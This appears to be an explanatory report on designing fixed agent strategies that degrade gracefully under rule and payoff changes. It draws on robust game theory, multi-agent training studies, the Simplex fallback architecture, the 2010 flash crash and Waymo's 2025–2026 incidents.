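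In this example game, each player has two actions. The agent chooses the row and the opponent chooses the column. The table shows the agent's payoffs, and the opponent loses whatever the agent wins.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

If the agent plays row 1 with probability p, it averages 3p − 1 against column 1 and 1 − 2p against column 2. Its guarantee is the smaller of these two numbers. The guarantee is highest when they are equal, which happens at p = 0.4 and gives 0.2. Against an opponent who always plays column 1, this equilibrium mix still averages only 0.2, although always playing row 1 would earn 2.

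Now suppose that the payoffs change after deployment, but none of them by more than e. Let A(i, j) be the old payoff for row i and column j, B(i, j) the new one, and x_i the probability with which the agent plays row i. Then for every column j:

Σ x_i · B(i, j) ≥ Σ x_i · (A(i, j) − e) = Σ x_i · A(i, j) − e

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the agent's average against each column falls by at most e. An opponent who mixes columns only averages these results, so the guarantee also falls by at most e. The argument holds for any fixed mix, equilibrium or not. Balachander, Guha and Raskin (2020), in *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games*, prove the same bound for games that never end and are scored by long-run average payoff.

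The best possible guarantee can also rise by at most e. If it rose by more, the same bound implies that the strategy achieving it would have guaranteed more than the old optimum in the old game, which is impossible. An agent that keeps its old equilibrium mix therefore has a guarantee at most 2e below the best one in the new game.

If the payoff of 2 drops to 0.5, then e = 1.5 and the agent averages 1.5p − 1 against column 1. Its old mix now guarantees only −0.4. This is 0.6 less than before, well within the bound, because the agent plays the affected row only 40% of the time. The new optimum, p = 4/7, guarantees about −0.143.

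The new optimum uses row 1 more often, even though its payoff has fallen, because the opponent now has more reason to choose column 1, where playing row 2 loses a point. A designer who responded to the lower payoff by cutting row 1 to 30% would reduce the guarantee to −0.55.

| Probability of row 1 | Guarantee in the old game | Guarantee in the changed game | Larger shortfall from the best guarantee |
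|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.257 |
| 0.473 | 0.053 | −0.290 | 0.147 |
| 0.571 | −0.143 | −0.143 | 0.343 |

Playing 4/7 from the start lowers the guarantee in the old game by 0.343 and raises it by 0.257 in the new game if the change happens. For a designer who cares about the average guarantee, this is worthwhile only if the probability of the change is above 57%. The mix in the middle row is a compromise, with a guarantee 0.147 below the best available in either game.

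### Changes that escape the bound

The proof compares each payoff with the one in the same cell before the change, so it requires both players to keep the same actions. If the opponent gains a third action that gives the agent −5 in either row, the guarantee drops to −5, even though none of the original payoffs has changed. If the agent loses one of its own actions, it can no longer play its mix, and the result depends on what the software does instead.

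A rule change can also leave the actions unchanged and still make the bound useless. If a poker novelty reorders the ranking of hands, a hand that used to win the pot may lose it, and e is then as large as the stakes. Small rule changes can also add up over many rounds. If a new rule adds a 1% chance per round of losing everything, that loss will occur in 63% of 100-round matches.

In games that are not zero-sum, the bound still applies to what an agent can guarantee by itself, but that is often very little. With the default payoffs that Kejriwal and colleagues use for the Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 10, R = 6, P = 1 and S = 0), an agent can guarantee itself only 1 point per round, by always defecting, while mutual cooperation gives each player 6. To get more, an agent must rely on the other player's response, which a small change can alter.

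Balachander and colleagues give an example in which a leader announces a strategy and a follower picks the reply that is best for itself. The leader's best strategy earns 10, but if payoffs change by less than 0.6, another reply can become slightly better for the follower, and the leader gets 0. To guard against this, they assume that the follower may choose any reply within some margin of its best one. The margin has to be twice the largest expected payoff change, because the payoff for one reply may fall by that much while the payoff for another rises by the same amount. With a margin of 1.2, the leader picks a different strategy, which earns 8 in the original game and more than 7.4 in every game whose payoffs are within 0.6 of the original's.

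### Preparing for a set of games

Designers who expect changes can choose a strategy for a whole set of possible games. As *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) recounts, Aghassi and Bertsimas introduced this approach in 2006 under the name of robust games. The older theory of Bayesian games requires a probability for each possible game, whereas a robust game requires only the set U of games. For a zero-sum game, the robust strategy is the mix x that solves

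maximise over x: the minimum of Σ x_i · G(i, j), over all games G in U and all columns j

If U is a short list of games with the same rows, a designer can place their columns side by side and solve the result as a single game. For the two games above, this gives p = 4/7 and a guarantee of −0.143 in both.

A designer may have only partial information about the probabilities of different payoffs. *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-averse Players* (2016) models this case with a set of probability distributions over the payoffs. The model includes ordinary, Bayesian and robust games as special cases.

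Robust Markov games extend the idea to changes in the transition rule. In a Markov game, the players' actions in the current state determine their payoffs and, through this rule, the probabilities of the next state. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) defines an uncertainty set for each agent, containing all the transition rules within a certain radius of the expected rule. The agent maximises its total payoff under the worst rule in that set. In a robust Nash equilibrium, no agent can improve its own worst case by changing only its own policy.

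Much recent work concerns how much data learning such policies takes. According to *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), Jiao and Li found a method in 2024 whose data needs grow with the sum of the number of actions each agent has, rather than the product. For ten agents with five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is nearly 9.8 million. *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that learns from recorded games, even if the records cover only some of the possible situations.

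A robustness guarantee may cover only very small changes. In a method that Ma and colleagues published in 2023, the maximum radius of change depends on the number of states, the length of the game, the desired accuracy and the smallest transition probability. With 100 states, 10 steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and a smallest probability of 0.01, the radius can be at most 0.001.

*Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) compares a robust learner with an ordinary one, both facing a worst-case adversary throughout training. The robust learner's worst-case score rose steadily and settled at a high level, while the ordinary learner's stayed lower. But the robust learner had trained against this kind of adversary, so the result is little evidence of how well it would handle changes outside the uncertainty set.

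In a zero-sum stochastic game, which is a Markov game with opposed payoffs, designers need less preparation for uncertainty about how long play will last. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, describe a classic result by Mertens and Neyman that, with finitely many states and actions, a single strategy is nearly optimal for every sufficiently long game. The strategy has to react to the payoffs it observes, but its rule for doing so can stay fixed. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) examines more general ways of weighting future payoffs and notes that such a strategy may not exist with infinitely many states or actions.

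### Sets that are too narrow or too wide

The distance measure used to define an uncertainty set determines which changes the set can include. Under the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a set of finite radius excludes any rule that gives positive probability to a previously impossible outcome. In Monopoly, such a set could include two loaded dice but not three fair ones, because three dice can roll 13 or more.

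Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, avoid this problem by measuring how much probability would have to move from one action to another. They use this measure to define a set of possible behaviours of the other players, centred on the behaviour expected in equilibrium. A set with radius zero gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The widest set allows any behaviour and gives a security strategy, which maximises the worst possible payoff.

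In the main example, a self-driving car approaches a family waiting to cross the road. The car can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. If the car maintains its speed and the family crosses, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family. The radius here is the largest change in probability that each side allows for in the other's behaviour.

| Radius | Equilibria |
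|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Maintain and wait; stop and cross; a mixed equilibrium |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | Decelerate and wait; stop and cross; a mixed equilibrium |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | Decelerate and wait |
| 0.66 and above | Stop and wait |

If the radius is too small, the car may drive on at full speed because it assumes the family will wait. Decelerating has a higher average payoff and a lower variance even if only 3% of families cross anyway. If the radius is too large, the car stops while the family waits, and neither makes progress. The answer is the same over a wide range of radii between these extremes, so the car's designers would not need to know the radius precisely.

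In other games, the robust mix can lose much more in the expected game than it gains in the worst one. If the designers of the two-by-two agent allow for the payoff of 2 falling as low as −0.9, the robust mix plays row 1 about 95% of the time. This lowers the guarantee in the expected game from 0.2 to −0.905 but raises it in the worst game by only 0.055. If they allow for a fall to −1, every mix has the same worst case, so the method can't help choose between them.

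Caution does not always lower an agent's payoff. In Lanzetti and colleagues' inspection game, a worker can shirk or work, and an employer can inspect or not. In the ordinary equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time. Solving their payoff table for a radius of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.4 for both shirking and inspecting. The worker's average payoff rises from 5 to 5.4, and the employer's from −2.5 to −1.4. Both gain because both are cautious, but the designer of a single agent cannot count on other agents being cautious too.

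### Training in many environments and with many co-players

Computing a robust strategy requires a precisely defined set of games, whereas training one requires only a program that generates varied situations. The simplest method is domain randomisation, which draws a new environment at random for each episode. A policy that has memorised one layout does badly in the others, so training favours policies that respond to what they observe. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, training with random noise similarly improved performance under noise, but slightly reduced it without noise.

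Designers can also vary the co-players. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, and it may cycle through the same strategies as it forgets how to beat earlier versions. Fictitious self-play trains the agent against all earlier versions equally often, although many are too weak for it to learn much from. Prioritised fictitious self-play picks opponents more often if the agent tends to lose to them. With a weight of (1 − win rate)², for example, an opponent that the agent beats half the time appears 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

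Varying only the environments or only the co-players can miss the most damaging combinations, as in Samvelyan's regret table. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, present a training method that searches for these combinations. It works as follows:

1. The method keeps frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training as co-players. Each co-player has its own store of environments in which the agent had high regret.
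2. For each episode, the method selects a co-player. About 90% of the time, this is the one whose store contains the environment with the highest regret.
3. In half of the episodes, the agent plays in a stored environment and learns from the result.
4. In the other half, it plays in a newly generated environment without learning. If its regret is high enough, the environment goes into the store.

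Regret is a better target here than a low score. The generator sometimes produces mazes in which the two players cannot reach each other. A search for low scores might keep choosing these mazes, but their true regret is zero because no policy could do better in them. In the two-by-two game, using regret as the objective leads to the compromise of 0.473, whereas maximising the worst-case payoff leads to 0.571.

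Samvelyan and colleagues tested the method in laser tag and car racing. They compared it with six combinations of existing methods, each of which chose environments at random or by regret and used one of the three forms of self-play. The agents then played each other on 13 laser-tag levels and 21 Formula 1 tracks that none had seen in training. MAESTRO's agents had the best overall results in both games. In a comparison on four levels and three tracks, they also beat specialists trained only on the test environment for the same number of updates. Results were worse when the researchers selected co-players at random or by win rate instead of by regret.

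The method also has a theoretical guarantee for two-player zero-sum games where both players see everything. An agent that reaches the training equilibrium plays a Nash equilibrium strategy in every training environment. But Samvelyan and colleagues do not establish when training reaches that equilibrium. The method must also estimate regret, for instance from the best score seen so far in an environment, and that estimate is too low if no agent has yet found the best play. The method can only prepare an agent for environments that its generator can produce. Every laser-tag level had the same rules and actions, so the tests do not show how the agents would handle a new rule.

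### Training for cooperation with strangers

Self-play has a different weakness in cooperative games. Two copies of an agent can settle on an arbitrary convention, such as always passing on the left, and neither has any reason to try another. The agent then fails when it meets a partner it has not trained with that follows a different convention.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that training in varied environments can work better than training with a varied population of partners, the usual way to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. They trained agents by self-play alone, with a new layout in each episode. In a simple test, two agents had to move to different green squares. Agents trained on random layouts scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout they had never seen, where perfect play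 would score 0.955. Agents trained by ordinary self-play on that layout often failed with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained on it with a population of partners did better there but failed when the squares moved.

A probable reason is that a convention such as "red goes up" is useless when the squares could be anywhere, so the agent has to watch where its partner is going, which also helps with a partner it has never met.

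Jha and colleagues repeated the experiment in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Their generator can create about 10¹⁷ kitchens, and they trained agents with each method for 3 billion steps. Agents trained in a single kitchen with two of the methods, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, scored zero every time on 100 new kitchens. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with partners at different stages of learning. E3T adds randomness to a partner's moves and trains the agent to predict them.

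Eighty people then played with the agents in two kitchens that the varied-environment agents had not seen. These agents scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, both of which had trained in those kitchens. People still rated the varied-environment agents as more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents, and bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person who plays badly can lower the score, so the ratings and the scores may measure different things.

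Further training in one kitchen improved the agents' results with new partners there but worsened their results in other kitchens. Designers of a fixed strategy have to settle this trade-off before deployment.

No agent trained with both many partners and many kitchens, so the experiments do not show that varied partners are unnecessary. The new kitchens also resembled the training ones, because the generator took its walls from the same five standard layouts and always used the same rules. The agents that scored zero had trained in only one kitchen, so their failure shows how badly a single environment prepares an agent for others, but is weaker evidence about the value of a partner population.

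### Variety of the right kind

Training on one type of disturbance may not help with another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. After training, the researchers froze the policies and tested them under 13 disturbances to the agents' observations, actions or environment.

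Policies that coped well with disturbed actions did not necessarily cope with disturbed observations or a changed environment. Policies that tolerated a small disturbance to every agent could fail when a larger one affected a single agent. Good performance under normal conditions correlated with robustness to mild disturbances, but the correlation weakened as the disturbances became more severe.

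The training method influenced which disturbances a policy could handle. MADDPG, which adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training, did better with unreliable actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO, which explore mostly early in training, did better with unreliable observations. Giving all agents the same network often reduced robustness, perhaps because the agents could not specialise and because disturbing some of them made the shared policy unreliable for the rest.

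Choosing the best training settings for each task improved normal performance by an average of 53%, robustness by 35%, and recovery after a disturbance ended by 60%. These figures probably overstate what designers could expect in an open world, because Li and colleagues chose the settings based on results under the same 13 disturbances used to test them. A fairer test would be to choose the settings using some disturbances and measure the gains under others.

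### When a simple rule is enough

A simple rule makes fewer assumptions that new conditions can violate, but the ones it does make still matter. In the MOASEI wildfire contest, the rule of fighting the smallest fire did about as well as two neural networks. The rule uses each fire's current size, so it still works when new fires appear, and designers don't have to predict them. But on the larger grid in the *PLATO* experiments, fighting the strongest fire was better, so designers still have to know which rule suits the conditions.

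A simple rule can also be fragile. Jha and colleagues suggest that agents trained in one kitchen learn instructions such as "move to the third cell from the left and interact", which are easy to describe but useless in a kitchen with a different layout. "Cook the onions and deliver them" is just as short and applies in every kitchen.

Other simple rules, like folding every poker hand, get steady results only because they never achieve much. The car that always stops has a payoff of zero whatever the pedestrians do, although decelerating would earn more if they nearly always wait.

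### Ensembles and deliberate randomness

An ensemble combines several fixed strategies. If the agent draws one at random before each match, the ensemble's expected score under any condition is the average of its members' scores. It therefore can't beat the best member under that condition, but its worst case can be better than any member's. In the original two-by-two game, always playing row 1 and always playing row 2 each have a worst case of −1, while an ensemble that uses them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 guarantees an expected score of 0.2.

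An ensemble works only if its members have different weaknesses. In the Go experiments, most of the new attacks on the strengthened programs were variations on the same tactic, which uses a ring of stones. An ensemble of programs that all misjudge such rings would gain little.

Members can also vote on each move. If three members each make a mistake 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% of the time when they always make the same mistakes. If the members are deterministic, the vote is too, so an intelligent opponent with a copy of the ensemble can predict every move. Choosing one member at random before each match prevents this at first, but in a long match the opponent may work out which member it is facing.

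Randomness also helps when the agent must act before it knows which of several problems it faces. Suppose that one of two roads is closed. A driver who always takes the same road may never get through, while one who tosses a coin to choose gets through half the time. But if an adversary can close a road after seeing which one the driver takes, tossing a coin doesn't help. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states the general result for robust Markov decision problems. A policy without randomness is good enough if the worst case can be different for each action, but the best policy may have to randomise if a single worst case must apply to all the actions in a state.

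Uncertain payoffs can be another reason to randomise. *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) shows that an agent's worst-case payoff equals its expected payoff minus a penalty, which depends on the set of possible errors. If every payoff can independently be up to e too high, the penalty is e whether or not the agent randomises. If instead the sum of the squared errors is limited, the penalty is proportional to the square root of the sum of the agent's squared probabilities. That square root is 1 for a single action and 0.32 for an even mix of ten, so mixing evenly removes about two thirds of the penalty. This is worthwhile if the ten actions have similar expected payoffs, but not if nine of them are bad.

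Randomness can also make an agent look more robust while lowering its score. Suppose an agent's score drops from 0.9 to 0.5 after a change, while random play scores 0.3 both before and after. If the agent plays randomly in half of its matches, its average score drops only from 0.6 to 0.4. The loss is half as large, but the agent does worse both before and after the change. A steady score alone, like that of the random poker player in the tournament by Kejriwal and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence of a good design.

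## What can be built around a fixed strategy so that it fails mildly?

A designer can pair the main strategy with a more cautious fallback, a monitor that checks the main strategy's assumptions, and a rule for switching to the fallback when those assumptions seem to fail. The designer settles all four before deployment, so the agent as a whole still has a fixed strategy. It can only switch to the fallback it was given, whereas an adaptive agent could work out a new strategy after a change.

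In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, suppose the main strategy always cooperates, the fallback always defects, and the designer wants at least 90 points from 100 rounds against any opponent. With the default payoffs (T = 10, R = 6, P = 1, S = 0), defecting earns at least 1 point per round. The monitor adds the agent's points so far to the number of rounds left and subtracts 90. The result is how many points the agent can still lose and be sure of reaching 90. It starts at 10, falls by 1 whenever the opponent exploits the agent, and rises by 5 whenever both cooperate. If it reaches zero, the agent defects for the rest of the match.

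Against an opponent that always defects, this agent cooperates for 10 rounds, defects for 90 and ends with 90 points, instead of the 0 it would get by always cooperating. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it never switches and collects the usual 600. But that minimum of 90 depends on P. If a novelty lowers P to −5, the agent that switches ends with −450 points, while one that kept cooperating would have ended with 0. The fallback therefore helps only if its own assumptions still hold after a change that makes the main strategy fail.

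### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a standard version of this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other, Bubble Sort, is slow but proven correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A checker tests whether its result is in order, and a timer limits how long it may take. If the result is out of order or late, Bubble Sort sorts the items instead, so the final output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

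A steering command is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the fallback could still recover after the command. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that a simpler secondary controller can stabilise. The secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a predefined roll and pull-up manoeuvre.

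*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) defines the switching rule using a set of recoverable states. Every state in the set satisfies the safety limits, and from any of these states the fallback can keep the system inside the set indefinitely. The monitor must switch to the fallback if the next time step could take the system outside the set.

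Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the main strategy can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Before the next check, the car could cover about 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor has to switch to the fallback once the gap falls below about 43.2 metres.

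Switching back needs a wider margin than switching to the fallback, or the two controllers may alternate rapidly near the threshold. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, called chattering, in safety filters that correct individual commands. Chattering makes the motion jerky and wears out the machinery. Mehmood and colleagues return control to the main strategy only when the margin is several times the one that triggers the fallback, so that at least that many time steps pass before the next switch.

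The safety guarantee holds only under these conditions:

- The system starts in a recoverable state.
- The monitor has accurate information about the current state and a correct model of what could happen next.
- The fallback can in fact keep the system recoverable.
- The monitor and the fallback run correctly in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a fault in the operating system can remove the guarantee by crashing either of them.
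- Faults in the main strategy cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback.

In an open world, the model of what could happen next is a likely point of failure. If rain halves the car's braking power, it needs 80 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumes a dry road switches to the fallback 43.2 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 13.6 m/s even though every component worked as designed. A designer could make the monitor assume a wet road at all times, but the fallback would then take over at about 84 metres on dry roads too, nearly twice as early as necessary.

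Jäger and colleagues reduce this drawback by calculating recoverable regions for different conditions at design time and combining them according to the current conditions. They also prepare several fallbacks that the monitor can switch between to recover faster. In simulations and on a physical path-following robot, the system remained safe when the researchers introduced faults and when the main controller was a program trained to imitate examples. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. However, the method can only choose among conditions that its designers have analysed, so if they covered only dry and wet roads, it would have no region for ice.

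*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance proof that the fallback is safe with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands. Systems of this kind can keep the last plan that passed the check and carry it out if a new plan fails. But the check uses a model to predict the future, so an unnoticed loss of braking power would make its predictions wrong too.

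### How long a monitor takes to detect a change

Many game-playing agents have no equivalent of the distance to an obstacle. The simplest monitor for them tracks their win rate, but it is slow to detect a change. Suppose an agent normally wins half its games and a novelty reduces this to 30%. After each game, the monitor can divide the probability of the results so far at a 30% win rate by their probability at 50%. A win multiplies this ratio by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and a loss multiplies it by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. If the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 100, an agent whose win rate is still 50% has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering it.

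After the change, the logarithm of the ratio rises on average by

0.3 · ln 0.6 + 0.7 · ln 1.4 ≈ 0.082

per game. It has to reach ln 100 ≈ 4.6, which takes about 56 games, or slightly more because the last step usually overshoots. By then the agent has won about 11 fewer games than it would have without the novelty. The same calculation for other win rates gives the following results.

| Win rate after the change | Average games until the alarm | Wins lost by then |
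|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 5 |
| 30% | 56 | 11 |
| 40% | 229 | 23 |
| 45% | 919 | 46 |

Halving the size of the drop roughly quadruples the delay, so the smaller drop causes about twice the total loss before the alarm. The figures are optimistic because they assume that the monitor starts counting when the change occurs and is set to test for the correct new win rate. In the example GNOME series of 40 games with a novelty from game 10, only 31 games contain the novelty, so the series would usually end before this monitor detected a drop to 30%.

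Monitoring the rules directly is much faster. If Monopoly gains a third die, a monitor that counts the dice detects it on the first roll. A monitor that records only the total confirms the change the first time the total exceeds 12. This happens in 26% of rolls with three dice, so it takes about four rolls on average. A loaded die takes longer to detect. If one die shows a six 25% of the time instead of 17%, a test with the same 1% false-alarm level needs about 206 rolls. A game in GNOME can last over a thousand turns, so the monitor would probably raise the alarm during the first game.

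Direct monitoring can miss changes, however. A payoff monitor can check only the payoffs that players receive. Under novelty 20 of the 2026 study by Kejriwal and colleagues, for example, two players who always cooperate would never receive the new payoffs, although they could earn far more by taking turns to defect. Direct monitoring also covers only the assumptions that its designers thought to list. Monitoring results is slower but can detect any change that lowers the win rate, so using both makes sense.

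### What a false alarm costs

SAIL-ON's agents had to signal when they detected a novelty. A monitor with a fallback also changes what the agent does, so a false alarm can lower its score. Suppose the agent above plays 1,000 games and has a fallback that wins 40% of the time under either set of rules. If the change is present from the start, switching after 56 games gains about 94 wins. A false alarm early in the series loses about as many, but its probability is at most 1%, so the expected loss is at most about one win. The monitor is worthwhile if the chance of such a change is above roughly 1%.

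Setting the alarm at a ratio of 10 instead of 100 cuts the average delay from 56 games to 28, which saves about three wins if the rules change. But it also raises the chance of a false alarm to as much as 10%, which loses about nine more wins on average if the rules don't change. The lower ratio is therefore better only if the chance of a change is above about three quarters. A designer who is mainly worried about a single disaster would accept many more false alarms, because a long delay could then do far more harm than losing a few games.

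The number of monitors also matters. If an agent checks 20 assumptions independently, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%. Correct alarms can also trigger a fallback that does not help. When gravity changed moderately, for example, a fallback would have made the CartPole agent more cautious for no benefit. The agent should therefore switch only if the change makes the fallback better than the main strategy, and a violated assumption alone is not enough to establish that.

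### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Many trading programs follow fixed rules, and one became a well-known example of a rule that kept running after its assumptions had failed. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes US regulators' account of the crash. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

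This rule makes sense if heavy trading means many buyers are available. But volume also rises when traders rush to sell or pass contracts quickly among themselves, and the program then sells faster. In about 13 minutes it sold some 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,700 per minute. By 2:45:28, buy orders waiting in the market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. A price limit might have stopped the program earlier, but the fund would then have kept part of the risk it wanted to hedge.

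Other traders could not absorb so much selling. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts. As prices fell, the relationship between price changes and trading stayed the same as on the previous three days for high-frequency traders, the fastest intermediaries, but changed for slower market makers. These results cover whole groups, so they cannot show which firms switched off their programs.

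The exchange had its own monitor and fallback, called Stop Logic. It checks whether a chain of automatic orders is about to move the price beyond a set range, which was 6 index points for the E-mini. Like the Simplex monitor, it acts before the loss occurs. When it triggers, the exchange stops executing trades for a few seconds, but traders can still submit, change and cancel orders. An auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

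On 6 May, Stop Logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33 p.m., and by 3:08 they were almost back to their earlier level. The timing suggests the pause helped, although one event can't show what would have happened without it. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses in all markets.

The pause did not protect other markets. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a set level. While the futures were recovering, these and other sell orders pushed the prices of some shares and funds down further. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. A stop-loss order is a sensible fallback for one investor, but when many investors use them at once, each sale lowers the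 price and can trigger the next.

### Waymo's cars in San Francisco

More recently, a cautious response caused trouble when many of Waymo's driverless taxis used it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point. Videos showed several taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

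The cars did have a rule for dark traffic signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat these signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog of requests formed, and some of the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was smaller, and says they worked during smaller power cuts.

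This explanation seems plausible, but the post does not include the number of requests or the cars' waiting times, so readers cannot tell how much of the congestion the backlog caused. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively.

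In November 2026, the cars had the opposite problem and kept driving when they should have held back. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

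The department acted partly because an earlier repair had failed. Similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the new ones came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. The ban acted as a fallback imposed from outside. It removed the situation the cars could not handle reliably, while they continued to run on city streets.

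Waymo's overall safety record is strong. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. This finding is consistent with the reports of blocked streets and a closure entered without a collision, because a tally of injury crashes would not count those events. An average over millions of miles is also a poor measure of rare events that affect many cars at once, and the freeway incidents of November happened after the period analysed.

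### When many agents fall back at once

Tests of a single agent can miss the risk that many agents will fall back at once. Suppose a city has 100 driverless cars, and each is stopped by its fallback 1% of the time. If the cars stop independently, the chance that ten or more are stopped at once is less than one in ten million. If they all stop for the same reason, such as a power cut, all 100 are stopped 1% of the time. In both cases, each car has the same record and the average number of stopped cars is one. Designers therefore need to test the fallback by triggering it across the whole fleet with a common cause.

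Some fallbacks work only if other agents follow the same rules. In the distributed version of Simplex, each agent has its own monitor and fallback, and neighbours divide the responsibility for staying apart. For example, if two robots must reduce their closing speed by 4 m/s, each contributes 2 m/s. Mehmood and colleagues prove that a group of identical agents remains safe if all of them use this system and start in a recoverable state. But if one of the two robots is an outsider that doesn't slow down, only half of the reduction happens. To allow for outsiders, each robot would have to be able to make the whole reduction alone, which means keeping a greater distance from every other agent.

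Opponents can also trigger a fallback on purpose, for instance by making a large bet against a poker agent whose fallback is to fold. If the agent always folds to a bet of ten times the pot, every bluff of that size wins the pot. If it instead calls at least one time in eleven, using its best hands, and the bluffer loses whenever it calls, the bluff makes no profit on average. A fallback for competitive games should therefore guarantee a minimum average payoff against any opponent, as an equilibrium strategy does in a two-player zero-sum game.

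### Staggered responses, limits on stakes and human help

Agents that share a fallback can spread their responses over time. If 100 cars return to their depots over 20 minutes, only five per minute join the traffic. Traders could similarly set their stop-loss orders at different prices. But a trader who waits while others sell may get a worse price, so each has a reason to go first. An exchange can solve this by pausing the market for everyone, since nobody can then gain by selling sooner. Staggering is also unsuitable when each agent faces immediate danger, such as when a car must brake at once to avoid a collision.

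Limits on stakes reduce the damage done before a monitor raises an alarm. Suppose an agent makes even-money bets, each worth 1% of its starting funds, and its win rate drops from 50% to 30%. It loses 0.4 of a bet per game on average, or about 22% of its starting funds in the 56 games before the alarm. With bets of 5%, it would on average run out of money after 50 games. The limit works even if nobody has foreseen the cause of the losses, but it reduces the agent's profits in normal times. For physical systems, designers can limit the speed of vehicles, their number or where they operate.

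Human helpers can deal with situations no designer has listed, but only as many as they have time for. Staffing based on the average number of requests therefore fails when many cars need help at once. Suppose 20 people each answer a request in 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 per minute. If cars normally send 10 requests per minute, most get a prompt reply. If a power cut raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 per minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the last of them would wait half an hour.

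Designers can also plan what an agent does while it waits. Jäger and colleagues mention control systems that revert to a stored safe plan if a check doesn't finish in time. A car could pull over after a set delay instead of waiting in its lane, if it has somewhere to stop. Waymo's update should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut. A different event that makes many cars request help at once could still produce a backlog, unless the company has enough staff for the peak or the cars can wait without blocking the road.
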